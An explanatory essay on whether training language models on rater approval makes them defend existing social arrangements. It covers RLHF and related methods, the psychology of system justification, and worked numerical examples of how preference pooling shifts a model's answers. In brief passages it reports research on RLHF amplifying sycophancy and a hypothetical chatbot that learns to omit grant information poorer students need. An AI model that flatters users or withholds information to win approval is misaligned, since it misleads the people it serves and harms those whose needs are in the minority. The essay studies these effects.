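# Does training language models on human approval make them justify the status quo?

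## What is the claim, and what is approval-based training?

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text. Developers turn one into a chatbot by training it further, partly on judgements of which answers people like better. Approval-based training is any training that rewards a model for answers that raters prefer, whether the raters are people or other AI models.

The hypothesis is that approval-based training makes chatbots justify the status quo because raters reward inoffensive, balanced answers. An answer that condemns an existing social arrangement is more likely to annoy someone than one that accepts the arrangement or weighs it politely. A model that learns from those judgements would come to treat existing arrangements as fairer, or safer to keep, than the evidence warrants.

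"Justify the status quo" can mean that models avoid taking sides, that they prefer whatever already exists, or that they call existing arrangements just. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support another.

### From base model to chatbot

Developers first train a model to predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of text, which produces a base model. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, explains that base models complete text and do not follow instructions. Given a question about school funding, a base model may add more exam questions or continue as an angry letter to a newspaper. Even at this stage, what people wrote about schools, taxes and fairness in the training text affects which continuations the model produces.

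*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the next stages in detail. OpenAI turned its base model, GPT-3, into an assistant, InstructGPT, with the help of about 40 contractors.

The researchers first used instruction tuning, training GPT-3 to imitate good answers that contractors had written, on about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst for each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, so this method collects many preferences with little effort.

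The researchers used the rankings to fit a reward model, which predicts how much raters would like an answer. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Training raises that number for the answer the contractor preferred and lowers it for the other one. The rankings don't record the contractors' reasons. One contractor may have ranked a balanced answer first because it was better informed, and another because the blunt alternative was irritating, but the reward model gets the same data from both.

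The last step was optimisation. The language model wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. No person rated these answers. A penalty kept the language model close to its instruction-tuned version, which limited how much it could change to raise its scores. The comparisons, the reward model and the optimisation together make up reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

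Some details of the InstructGPT project seem likely to favour neutral answers, but they are limited evidence that the training did so. Ouyang and colleagues screened contractors partly on how well they flagged "sensitive" text, which included political and judgemental text as well as toxic and violent text. The rating form had boxes for "expresses opinion" and "expresses moral judgment". The instructions for the final evaluations listed "harm to institutions or resources necessary to human wellbeing" among the harms an answer should not cause. However, the reward model learned from the contractors' rankings, not from the boxes, and a contractor can notice that an answer is political without ranking it lower.

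The make-up of the data matters at least as much. Only about 1% of the prompts in the reward model's training set were requests for a moral judgement, and about 8% were requests for opinionated content. Most of the rest were ordinary requests to write, summarise or brainstorm something. So if a model trained this way answers questions about social justice in a consistent manner, much of that manner probably comes from raters' preferences on other kinds of prompts.

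### Other ways to train on approval

Direct preference optimisation trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a reward model or reinforcement learning (*Direct Preference Optimization*, 2023). *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, points out that this avoids generating new answers during training. The model still learns from the same raters' preferences. *Direct Preference Optimization* left open whether the model extends those preferences to unfamiliar questions in the same way as under RLHF.

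AI models can also replace some of the human raters. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), researchers at Anthropic kept human comparisons for helpfulness but had a language model choose the less harmful of two answers. The training steps after the comparisons stayed the same. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) explains that, for harmlessness, people now mainly decide on the written principles that the model applies, instead of labelling tens of thousands of pairs. A preference for inoffensive answers could then come from the principles or from the model, even if no crowd worker shares it.

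A third source is the users themselves. In April 2025 OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). These users have no rating instructions and are judging answers to their own questions.

Developers rarely reward approval alone. OpenAI said it rewards answers for being correct, helpful, safe, in line with its published rules for model behaviour, and liked by users. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that crowd workers help through "preference selection" and that post-training aims at the values in a written constitution. This complicates the hypothesis, since a chatbot may be even-handed about politics because raters liked that or because its developer wrote down that it should be.

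Developers also train models with rewards that a program checks, for instance by running a unit test on code. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) contrasts this with preference tuning, where a learned model scores the outputs. Program-checked rewards work for mathematics and programming, but no program can check whether a way of paying for schools is fair. On questions like that, developers have to rely on examples, written principles and someone's approval.

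### One question, four answers

Suppose a user asks, "Is it fair that schools in rich districts get more money than schools in poor ones?" The premise is true only in some places, so assume it is true where the user lives and that the money comes mainly from local taxes. Here are four answers a chatbot might give.

- It defends the arrangement: "Yes. A town that chooses to tax itself more for its schools is entitled to what it pays for, and local funding keeps decisions close to parents."
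- It criticises the arrangement: "No. Children do not choose where they live, and this system gives the most help to those who need it least."
- It gives a balanced answer: "People disagree. Supporters value local control and a town's right to spend its own taxes. Critics reply that a child's schooling should not depend on nearby house prices. Much turns on how you weigh the two."
- It declines: "I'd rather not take a position on a political question, but I can explain how school funding works."

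The balanced answer and the declining answer both avoid taking sides, but the balanced one is much more useful because it presents more than one side.

The defending answer may not show status quo bias, which is a preference for an option because it is already in place, when its merits are otherwise the same. *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (Samuelson and Zeckhauser, 1988) tested for this bias by varying only the framing of a choice. Some subjects imagined inheriting a sum of money and chose among several investments. Others imagined inheriting a portfolio with a significant portion already in one of those investments, and decided whether to change it. The options were the same, and the text stated that the tax and commission costs of switching were insignificant. If more subjects choose an investment when it is the one already held, its merits cannot explain the difference.

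The same comparison works for schools if we imagine a second country where the law gives every school the same money per pupil and some politicians propose local funding instead. A chatbot that defends local funding in both countries has a view about school finance, while one that defends local funding in the first and equal funding in the second is defending whatever is in place.

Omission bias, which is easy to confuse with this, is the tendency to judge harm from acting as worse than equal harm from not acting. *Omission and commission in judgment and choice* (Spranca, Minsk and Baron, 1991) illustrates it with a tennis player, John, who hopes his opponent will eat a salad dressing that will make the opponent ill. In one ending, John recommends the dressing. In another, the opponent orders it unprompted and John doesn't warn him. John's intention and the outcome are the same in both, so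 a person who thinks worse of John for recommending the dressing is penalising the act itself.

In politics, status quo bias and omission bias usually favour the same choice, because leaving a law alone takes no effort. They favour different choices when keeping things as they are requires action, a type of case that *Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994) discusses. If a school funding formula expires in December unless the legislature votes to renew it, status quo bias favours renewing the formula, while omission bias favours letting it lapse.

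System justification concerns what a model calls fair, not what it would choose. Jost and Banaji introduced the term in *The role of stereotyping in system-justification and the production of false consciousness* (1994) for psychological processes that help preserve existing social arrangements, even at the expense of a person's own interests. For a chatbot, the term can only sensibly refer to answers that defend existing arrangements as fair, legitimate or natural. The defending answer does this, but one such answer does not show a tendency, since the model might favour local funding everywhere, even where it is not the existing arrangement.

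Political lean is a model's average position on a left-right or similar scale, as measured by a given test. Many tests would score the defending answer as right-wing and the critical answer as left-wing. In the country with equal funding, they would do the reverse, because the left-wing answer there defends the system.

A model could have any one of these five tendencies without the other four. The table describes five imaginary models, each with a single tendency, answering questions about both countries.

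| The model's only tendency | "Is the present system fair?" | "Should we keep it?" |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding sides | Gives both sides, in both countries | Gives both sides, in both countries |
| Status quo bias | No, in both countries | Yes, in both, even if keeping it takes a vote |
| Omission bias | No, in both countries | Recommends whatever needs no vote |
| System justification | Yes, in both countries | Recommends the system with better results, in place or not |
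| Political lean (here, to the left) | No where funding is unequal, yes where it is equal | Recommends equal funding in both |

The status quo bias row is perhaps the least intuitive. A model can say plainly that local funding is unfair to poor children and that equal funding overrides towns that want to pay more, yet still advise each country to keep the system it has. It then favors the existing system without calling it fair. Real models presumably mix these tendencies, so a single answer to a single question is weak evidence.

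### What would count for and against

The claim that approval-based training makes models avoid taking sides is the easiest to check. It is supported if raters prefer balanced answers to answers of equal accuracy and quality that take a side, and if a model gives balanced answers or declines to answer more often after the training than before. If the model takes sides just as often afterwards, the claim is wrong. If the change appears only after the developer adds a written rule about political neutrality, the model does avoid taking sides, but approval is not the reason.

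To test whether models prefer whatever already exists, researchers need to describe the same policy as current to one copy of a model and as a proposal to another. If the claim is true, the model will pick the policy more often when it is described as current. The claim is false if the label makes no difference, or if the model drops the current policy whenever keeping it requires a vote. The descriptions must also account for legitimate reasons to keep a current policy, as Samuelson and Zeckhauser did with their line about taxes and commissions. For example, a model is not biased if it takes into account that changing a school system costs money and that people know more about how the present one performs.

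*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) proposes another check. We can apply it by asking a model whether the funding gap between rich and poor districts should be smaller, and then whether it should be larger. If the model rejects both changes, its answers imply that today's gap is about the best available, which needs a justification. There may be a good one, such as the disruption or expense of any change, so failing the test is a reason to suspect bias but does not prove it.

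The claim that models call existing arrangements fairer than the evidence warrants is the hardest to pin down, because there is no agreed measure of how fair a school system is. One indirect test is to swap the "current law" and "proposal" labels again, but ask the model to rate each policy's fairness instead of choosing between them. If it rates local funding as fairer when that is the law than when it is a proposal, that supports the claim, and equal ratings count against it. Another test is to check the facts in the answer. A model that defends unequal funding by understating the gap, or by asserting without evidence that money makes no difference to pupils, makes an error that readers can check. Stating the facts correctly and then favoring local control is a value judgment rather than a factual error.

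In all three claims, approval is also the cause of the tendency, which tests on a finished chatbot cannot establish. To test the cause, researchers have to compare the same model as a base model, after instruction tuning, and after approval-based training. If the base model already leans toward calling existing arrangements fair, its training text is the likelier source. If the tendency first appears with instruction tuning, the example answers are the likelier source. If approval-based training weakens the tendency, that is evidence against the hypothesis, even when the finished chatbot still shows some of it.

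## What is system justification, and how is it measured in people?

Jost and Banaji proposed system justification to explain why members of disadvantaged groups often accept unflattering stereotypes of their own group, even though the leading theories implied that they wouldn't.

In those theories, a stereotype defends either the holder's own position or behaviour (ego-justification) or a group they belong to (group-justification). For example, a parent in a rich school district who thinks poor families don't care about education has an excuse for her child's advantages and for her town's refusal to share its taxes. But a parent in a poor district may think the same about his own neighbours. His belief counts as system justification because it makes the funding gap look deserved, even though it excuses nothing he has done and makes his own group look bad.

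Men and women hold similar stereotypes about gender. If stereotypes were only excuses, the two groups would hold different ones, because they have different things to excuse. Jost and Banaji also cite Triandis and colleagues, who reported in 1982 that white, black and Hispanic Americans did not differ in their stereotypes of one another, despite their differences in status.

The 1994 paper uses the term "false consciousness" for beliefs that go against the interests of the person who holds them, or of their group, and so help keep that person disadvantaged. Under this definition, even a true belief can count as false consciousness if it harms the person in this way.

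### Why would anyone do this?

Researchers now usually define system justification as a motivation. According to Caricati and Owuamalam's *System Justification Among the Disadvantaged* (2020), the theory traces this motivation to three kinds of need. People have epistemic needs for certainty and predictability, existential needs for relief from distress and threat, and relational needs for a view of the world they share with the people around them. Believing that society is basically fair helps meet all three.

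The belief that the system is fair also suits rich people's interests, but not poor people's. The theory therefore predicts that poor people will feel an uncomfortable conflict between wanting a better deal and wanting the world to make sense. Deciding that the system is fair is often an easier way to resolve this conflict than changing the system.

The theory therefore predicts a palliative effect, meaning that system justification makes people feel better. Jost and Hunyady (2005), in *Antecedents and Consequences of System-Justifying Ideologies*, link system justification to less negative emotion for everyone and to weaker support for redistribution. But they add that it can lower the self-esteem and well-being of disadvantaged people.

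The evidence that system justification causes the comfort is weak. *Across borders and time* (Valdes, 2025) followed New Zealanders over four survey waves. In a simple model, people who justified the system more were later more satisfied with their lives, which in turn predicted that they would place themselves higher in society. The effect disappeared in a more robust model. Contented people may be more inclined to think society is fair.

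### Do disadvantaged people really defend the system?

Some disadvantaged people do justify the system, but the theory's boldest prediction is that under certain conditions they do so *more* than advantaged people. This prediction has not held up well. In *A cross-cultural test of competing hypotheses about system justification*, Valdes, Liu and colleagues (2024) analysed answers from 24,009 people in 42 countries and found that those with more income and education justified the system slightly more. Caricati and Owuamalam count some national surveys in favour of the prediction and more against it.

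An experiment supports the more modest claim that some people favour those above them over their own group. In *Trust as a mechanism of system justification*, Samson (2018) had 120 students play a game for money. Each player started with 5 or 10 units, assigned at random. The first player could send some of their units to a partner, the experimenter tripled the amount sent, and the partner could return any share. Poorer players sent on average 57% of their money to richer partners and 43% to equally poor ones. Richer players also sent more to rich partners (45%) than to poor ones (33%).

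A poorer player might expect a richer partner to be more generous, so this result alone is weak evidence of system justification. The follow-up experiments are more persuasive because the pattern appeared only among people who scored high on economic system justification, and it disappeared when the system in the game broke its own rules.

### The general scale

*Complementary Justice* (Kay and Jost, 2003) introduced the General System Justification Scale, the most common measure of system justification. It has eight statements about society as a whole, such as "In general, you find society to be fair". People rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 9. Two of the statements criticise society, so researchers subtract those ratings from 10 before averaging all eight.

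Suppose a British woman, Maya, answers as follows. Most of the statements are paraphrases.

| Statement | Maya's answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Society is generally fair | 4 | 4 |
| The political system works properly | 3 | 3 |
| Society needs radical restructuring (reversed) | 6 | 4 |
| Britain is the best country to live in | 7 | 7 |
| Most policies are good for the public | 5 | 5 |
| Everyone has a fair chance of wealth and happiness | 3 | 3 |
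| Society gets worse each year (reversed) | 7 | 3 |
| People usually get what they deserve | 4 | 4 |

The scores add up to 33, so Maya's average is 4.1. Without the reversal it would have been 4.9. Researchers should also check which end of the scale means agreement, because this varies. The UBC Sauder catalogue entry *System Justification* gives 1 as "strongly agree", while other researchers use 9 for full agreement, as this example does.

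Maya's average is fairly typical. *Is use of the general system justification scale across countries justified?* (Vesper, König and colleagues, 2022) reports averages among working adults of 4.28 in Britain, 4.47 in Germany and 3.93 in France. Maya scored highest on the statement about the best country to live in, which critics say measures national attachment rather than system justification. Without that statement, her average falls to 3.7.

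The scale predicts some of what it should, such as willingness to strike. In *Assessing System Justification in Czech Population Using the System Justification Scale*, Remr (2023) used a version with four answer options and total scores from 8 to 32. People who would definitely strike for better living conditions averaged 16.5, compared with 21.3 for those who definitely would not.

However, the scale can give misleading scores to people who answer every statement the same way. Someone who answers 5 to everything scores 5, which is above the average in all three countries that Vesper and colleagues surveyed. A chatbot that avoided taking sides this way would look more system-justifying than the average British, German or French worker, even though it hadn't called anything fair. Someone who agrees completely with every statement scores 7, because the two reversed statements lower the average.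 The same person would get the highest possible score on the short version that Valdes and colleagues used, which has four statements and no reversed ones.

### The economic scale

The Economic System Justification Scale, which Jost and Thompson published in 2000, has 17 statements, also rated from 1 to 9. UBC Sauder quotes its purpose as assessing the tendency to "legitimize economic inequality". One statement is "If people work hard, they almost always get what they want". Another, which is reverse-scored, is "Poor people are not essentially different from rich people".

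UC Santa Cruz's *Economic Justification* lists nine of the statements and marks four as reverse-scored. It doesn't mark the statement that there are no inherent differences between rich and poor, only differences in the circumstances of their birth. Someone who agrees with this is surely criticizing inequality, so anyone who followed the list as written would score it backwards.

A bigger problem is that the scale combines several attitudes. Jedinger and Kaminski (2023), in *The association between system-justifying ideologies and attitudes toward the social market economy*, cite work by Becker and Sparks showing that the scale measures perceived fairness, opposition to redistribution and the belief that inequality is natural. These need not go together, since a person can think inequality is natural and still want the state to reduce it.

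The economic scale also works as a measure of system justification only where the existing system is unequal. High scores go to people who defend large differences in wealth, so in the imaginary country with equal school funding, someone who defended the system might well score near the bottom.

### Related scales

Psychologists often use four other scales alongside these. Samson lists all four of the beliefs they measure among the ideologies that justify the status quo, but they have different content.

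| Scale | What high scorers believe | How it relates to system justification |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in a just world | People generally get fair outcomes and fair treatment | Concerns life in general, not particular institutions |
| Protestant work ethic | Hard work is virtuous and brings success | Gives a reason to think that rich people earned their position |
| Social dominance orientation | Some groups are superior and should rank above others | Favours hierarchy, whether or not it already exists |
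| Right-wing authoritarianism | People should obey established authorities, conform, and act harshly towards those who don't | Favours whatever order the authorities support |

Some of these scales measure more than one attitude. UC Santa Cruz's *Beliefs in a Just World* separates justice for oneself from justice for others, so a person may feel fairly treated but think that others are not. Jost and Thompson (1997) argue in *Group Justification and System Justification as Distinct Components of Social Dominance Orientation* that the dominance scale mixes favouring one's own group with wanting to preserve existing hierarchies, which conflict for members of low-status groups.

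Germany is a useful test because its "social market economy" combines competition with a large welfare state. Jedinger and Kaminski surveyed 886 German adults and found that those high in social dominance supported this system less, even though it was the status quo. Those high in authoritarianism supported the system as a whole slightly more, after controls, but supported its welfare component less. Authoritarians tend to hold right-wing economic views in Western capitalist countries and left-wing ones in formerly communist countries. Authoritarianism therefore seems closer than social dominance to a preference for the existing system, but neither is a good substitute for measuring that preference directly.

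### Is there a separate motive?

The main criticism is that ordinary self-interest and group loyalty already explain the findings. Caricati and Owuamalam describe a rival theory, the social identity model of system attitudes, which gives three reasons why disadvantaged people might support a system:

- They are trying to be accurate. If another group's superior position is plainly legitimate and stable, denying it would be unrealistic.
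- They hope that their group will rise within the system.
- They identify with something larger, such as their nation, and defending its institutions is a way of being loyal to it.

None of these requires a motive that works against people's interests. Our parent in the poor district, for example, might think the school system is fair because he expects his town to prosper.

Jost responds to the argument from hope by saying that hopeful people are not the ones defending the system. In *Ideology and the Limits of Self-Interest*, Jost, Langer and colleagues studied a representative sample of low-income Americans and found that those who expected to become rich were no more likely than the others to call the system legitimate. This is good evidence against the popular idea that poor people support capitalism because they expect to be rich one day. It is weaker evidence against the rival theory,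 which mainly concerns hope for one's group, and it doesn't address accuracy or national loyalty.

In *System Justification*, Jost, Liviatan and colleagues reviewed fifteen years of research and argued that the tendency is motivated. Experiments can help test this by changing what people see without changing their interests. In one by Kay and Jost, people who read about characters who were either poor but happy or rich but miserable then scored higher on the general scale than people who read about characters without this trade-off. Kay and Jost think the stories satisfied a wish to see the world as just. They may be right, but readers could also have treated the stories as information. If poor people are happier than rich people, inequality does less harm, and a reader with no emotional stake could draw the same conclusion.

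Researchers have a similar dispute about the scale itself. Vesper and colleagues note that some think it measures how people perceive the status quo, not a motive to defend it. I think any single answer could reflect either one. Someone who says "society is fair" may be thinking wishfully, or may be making a reasonable judgement because they live in a fairly decent country.

### Which country, and whose government?

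People also seem to answer these scales partly with the current government in mind. System justification theory predicts that conservatives will score higher than left-wing people whoever is in power, while the rival theories predict that each side will score higher when its own party governs. Valdes and colleagues found that people at both ends of the political spectrum justified the system more when the party they favoured was in power.

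Elections let researchers survey the same people before and after a change of government. Valdes surveyed 339 New Zealanders a month before the 2023 election, in which a coalition of right-leaning parties replaced a Labour government, and re-surveyed most of them three times afterwards. Right-leaning people scored higher on system justification even while Labour was in power, as Jost would predict. The gap widened after the right won, mostly because right-leaning people's scores rose. Left-leaning people's scores fell slightly and later partly recovered.

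The New Zealand study also examined why some of the losers kept defending the system. Contrary to the rival theory, optimism about the future did not keep their scores up, although the questions measured general optimism and not optimism about their group's prospects. Scores held up better in the later waves among left-leaning people who saw the result as a threat to their way of life, which fits Jost's claim that threat strengthens the motive. The election therefore gave each theory some support, since interests explained the broad difference between winners and losers and threat helped explain the exceptions.

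*Trajectories of psychological outcomes during the 2024 U.S. presidential election* (Stavrova et al., 2026) followed 623 people from three weeks before the vote to sixteen weeks after. Liberals began with more trust in institutions than conservatives, and Trump's victory reversed this. The shift began as the results came in, more than two months before he took office, so new policies can't have caused it. The survey measured trust, not system justification, but answers about whether the political system "operates as it should" are likely to shift in the same way.

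People can also defend one part of a society while rejecting another. *Making America great again* used a survey of 1,500 Americans taken shortly before the 2016 election. Support for Trump was associated with justifying the economic system and existing gender relations, but general system justification did not show the same pattern after adjusting for those two. Some voters apparently disliked the state of the country without blaming capitalism for it.

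Comparing countries on this scale is even harder. Vesper and colleagues examined 66 samples from 30 countries and concluded that the averages are not comparable between countries, because people with the same attitude may answer the statements differently. A higher average in Germany than in France may therefore reflect differences in translation or in what people take "society" to mean.

### Applying the theory to a model

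Nobody has established that a language model needs certainty, safety or company, or that it feels better after calling society fair. The usual explanation of system justification depends on those needs, so it doesn't apply to a model that lacks them. Much of the rival explanation doesn't apply either, because a model has no income to protect and no obvious group to be loyal to. The part about accuracy could still apply. A model might call an arrangement fair because the evidence it learned from supports that.

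Researchers can still test the pattern in a model's answers. Jost and Banaji originally attributed stereotypes to "information processing in an ideological environment" rather than individual motivations, and that description suits a language model well. People write a lot in defence of the arrangements they live under, and a model could learn to produce similar text without having the feelings that led people to write it.

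Researchers have already given chatbots questionnaires of this kind, but a total score would be hard to interpret. A chatbot has no country of its own, so researchers have to specify which society, and preferably which year and government, the statements refer to. Changing one thing at a time is more informative. For example, researchers could ask a model to rate the fairness of a school funding law, then ask again after showing it a paragraph in which a foreign critic attacks the country's schools. If the second rating is higher, the model is reproducing the human response to threat. This would be a finding only about the model's output, because the model might simply have learned how people reply to foreign critics.

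Raters' need for comfort could also influence a model's answers, even though the model has no such need itself. This could happen if people find it reassuring to hear that their society is fair and give higher ratings to answers that tell them so.

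## How could maximising approval favour existing arrangements?

Suppose raters do find it reassuring to hear that their society is fair. That preference affects a chatbot's answers only after training turns the raters' choices into scores, then uses the scores to make some answers more frequent and others less. Working through both steps by hand shows that a liking for inoffensive answers is not enough by itself to make a model defend the status quo.

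### From comparisons to scores

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the 1950s that converts the results of paired contests into ratings. It gives every answer a score, $r$, and assumes that a rater's choice between answers A and B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

Equal scores mean a 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead means a 73% chance, and a two-point lead means 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the raters' choices as closely as possible.

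### From scores to answers

Optimisation then rewards high scores, minus the penalty for drifting from the instruction-tuned starting model. The penalty is a number, beta, multiplied by the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. *Direct Preference Optimization* gives the solution that training would reach if it worked perfectly:

$$\pi(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

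The formula multiplies the starting model's probability of giving an answer, $\pi_0(y)$, by the exponential of reward divided by beta. Dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1 again. A small beta means a weak penalty and so strong pressure to please.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) describes this kind of training as a Bayesian update, in which the starting model is the prior and the reward is the evidence. If raters like two political answers equally, the reward doesn't favour either, so their relative frequency stays where the training text and the example answers put it. A model that defended local school funding twice as often as it criticised it would still do so after training.

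The formula also shows what happens to any trait an answer can have, such as being balanced or calling a law fair. Increasing $1/\beta$ slightly makes each answer's probability grow in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the current average. Adding this up over all the answers with trait $g$ gives

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[g]}{d(1/\beta)} = \mathrm{Cov}(g, r)$$

where the covariance is taken over the answers the model gives at that level of pressure. For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the covariance equals $p(1-p)$ times the gap in average reward between answers with the trait and answers without it, where $p$ is the trait's current frequency. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove closely related results and use them to explain why models become more inclined to agree with users. They also point out that under strong pressure a few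 answers with very high rewards can outweigh the average, so a trait may become more common at one value of beta and less common at another.

If defences of existing laws tend to be more politely worded than attacks on them, rewarding politeness will make defences more common, even if no rater has an opinion about the laws. Moral questions were very rare in InstructGPT's training data, so rewards for traits like tone may explain much of how a model like it answers them.

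### The school question in numbers

Suppose a model gives only three answers to the earlier question about rich and poor school districts: one critical of local funding, one balanced and one defending it. Of its raters, 40% are critics of local funding, 40% are defenders and 20% are moderates. These percentages are invented, as are the raters' approval scores below, which run from 0 to 1.

| | Critical answer | Balanced answer | Defending answer |
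|---|---|---|---|
| Critics (40%) | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Defenders (40%) | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Moderates (20%) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.48 |

Four raters in five like one of the one-sided answers best, but the balanced answer has the highest average because nobody dislikes it much.

Now suppose the starting model gives the critical answer 40% of the time, the balanced answer 20% and the defending answer 40%, and the reward is average approval. The balanced answer's average approval is 0.16 higher than that of either other answer. At a beta of 0.1, training multiplies its frequency relative to each of the others by the exponential of 0.16/0.1, which is about 5, so it rises from 20% to about 55% of answers. At a beta of 0.05, the factor is about 25 and the balanced answer reaches 86%.

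This supports the claim that approval makes models avoid taking sides, but not the other two claims. The answer defending existing arrangements becomes rarer at exactly the same rate as the critical one.

Maximising approval favours a defence of the system only if something breaks the symmetry between critics and defenders. Suppose critics object less to the defending answer than defenders do to the critical one, and rate the defending answer 0.3 instead of 0.1. The defending answer's average approval then rises to 0.56.

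| | Critical | Balanced | Defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Symmetric approval, beta 0.1 | 22% | 55% | 22% |
| Symmetric approval, beta 0.05 | 7% | 86% | 7% |
| Critics more tolerant, beta 0.1 | 18% | 43% | 39% |
| Critics more tolerant, beta 0.05 | 5% | 67% | 27% |

With tolerant critics and a beta of 0.1, the model defends local funding more than twice as often as it criticises it. The main change from training is that the model criticises less. It defends local funding no more often than it did before training. The defending answer peaks at about 41%, when beta is around 0.23, and becomes less common at lower values as the balanced answer replaces it. Someone who tested only the finished chatbot might therefore wrongly conclude that training had taught it to defend the system.

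For training to favour existing arrangements, raters' leniency must also depend on which policy is the law. They would have to be more lenient towards local funding where that is the law and towards equal funding where that is the law. If they favoured the same policy everywhere, training would produce only a political lean.

### What happens when raters disagree

Using average approval as the reward makes sense for thumbs-up ratings, where a reward of 0.64 could mean that 64% of users press the button. Comparisons contain less information, because a critic who prefers the balanced answer to the one defending existing arrangements makes the same choice whether she finds the defence slightly weak or outrageous.

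In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied what a reward model learns when raters' choices depend on "hidden context", which is anything that affects a choice but isn't an input to the model, including who the rater is. They proved that pooling such choices ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that a rater prefers the answer to another answer.

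*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that a reward model's scores rank answers by their win rates. Fitting the scores stops when each answer's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its actual win rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores must put the answers in the same order as their actual win rates. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can score each answer independently. Real reward models have to generalise from limited data, and the paper describes cases where such a model ranks two answers the wrong way round even though every rater agrees about them.

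If raters in the school example always choose the answer they approve of more, the balanced answer beats the critical one 60% to 40%, because defenders and moderates both prefer it. It beats the defending answer by the same margin, and the two one-sided answers tie. The Borda counts are therefore 0.60 for the balanced answer and 0.45 for each of the others, so they rank the answers in the same order as average approval.

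However, the balanced answer now leads only because of the moderates. With equal numbers of critics and defenders and no moderates, all three answers would have a Borda count of 0.50, although the balanced answer would still have the highest average approval, at 0.6 compared with 0.5 for the others.

The common description of Borda count as a rule that rewards compromise is only roughly right. Halpern and colleagues write that it favours widely acceptable options over strongly supported ones, and mention the old complaint that this helps bland options. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people choosing a colour. Two rank the colours red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Red wins by seven points to blue's six because nobody puts it last, even though a majority likes blue best. But *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025)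 constructs a case in which Borda count passes over a "compromise candidate" that would have served people well.

In the colour example, blue beats red by three votes to two once green, which nobody likes best, is removed. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) discusses a related problem, in which adding near-copies of an existing answer changes the rewards. Whether criticism ranks above defence can therefore depend partly on which other answers the model happened to write for the raters to compare.

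Comparisons also change which asymmetries matter. When critics raised their approval of the defending answer from 0.1 to 0.3, they still liked it least, so their choices and the Borda counts would not change. But if the moderates, who were indifferent between the one-sided answers, now rated the defending answer 0.41 and the critical answer 0.40, the defending answer would beat the critical answer by 60% to 40%. Its average approval would rise by only 0.002.

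This result is an extreme case, because real people choose less consistently. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each rater chooses with some randomness and is more likely to pick the answer they prefer when they prefer it strongly. The data then partly reflect how strongly raters feel, but they prove that comparisons still can't fully recover average approval. A weak preference shared by some people may therefore affect a model more than a strong one held by others. Weak preferences may also be common. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some ratings reflect only a weak preference, or none.

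Maximising approval can favour existing arrangements because each person's choice counts equally, however much is at stake for them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are US government grants for low-income students. This information may decide whether poorer students can afford college, but more users find it mildly tedious, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. It would similarly learn to leave out a complaint about an arrangement that badly hurts a few people and suits everybody else.

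### Does criticism offend more people than defence?

Criticism of school funding often blames someone, such as parents who buy their way into good districts or the legislators who let them. A defence of the current system can praise local control without accusing anybody. So critics of the system might tolerate a polite defence more easily than its supporters would tolerate an accusation.

Defending existing arrangements can also offend people. A parent in a poor district is unlikely to approve of an answer saying that towns are entitled to what they pay for. In a large American survey reported in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026), people gave almost the same approval to conservative answers (0.48) and liberal answers (0.47) written for the opposing side. This gives some reason to doubt that attacking current law offends people more than defending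 it, but doesn't rule it out, because the conservative and liberal sides don't map neatly onto defending and attacking current law.

A reward model might also penalise criticism for reasons unrelated to raters' opinions of it. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every word or word fragment in their vocabularies as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Some of the models put terms for minority groups near the very bottom, probably because these terms appear often in the rejected answers of safety training data. People who criticise an arrangement usually have to name the group it hurts, so if the low scores carried over to full sentences, criticism would lose points however reasonable it was. One-word replies to a strange question are weak evidence that this happens,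 but it would be easy to test with whole paragraphs.

### Do familiar ideas read better?

People have heard the case for their own institutions many times, so it may seem clearer and more sensible to them than the case for an alternative. A rater with no opinion about school funding could choose the answer that defends the current system because it reads more smoothly. Comparisons between answers magnify the effect of this kind of tie-breaking.

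There is some evidence that reward models and human raters favour familiar text. Christian and colleagues found that most of the ten reward models they tested gave higher scores to more frequent English words. After they controlled for how positive or negative the words were, the effect was significant in five models for the "greatest thing" question, two for the "best thing" and eight for the "worst thing". They suspect that the preference comes from the base models on which developers build reward models. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites research that finds a similar preference for familiar text, or typicality bias, in human raters' choices.

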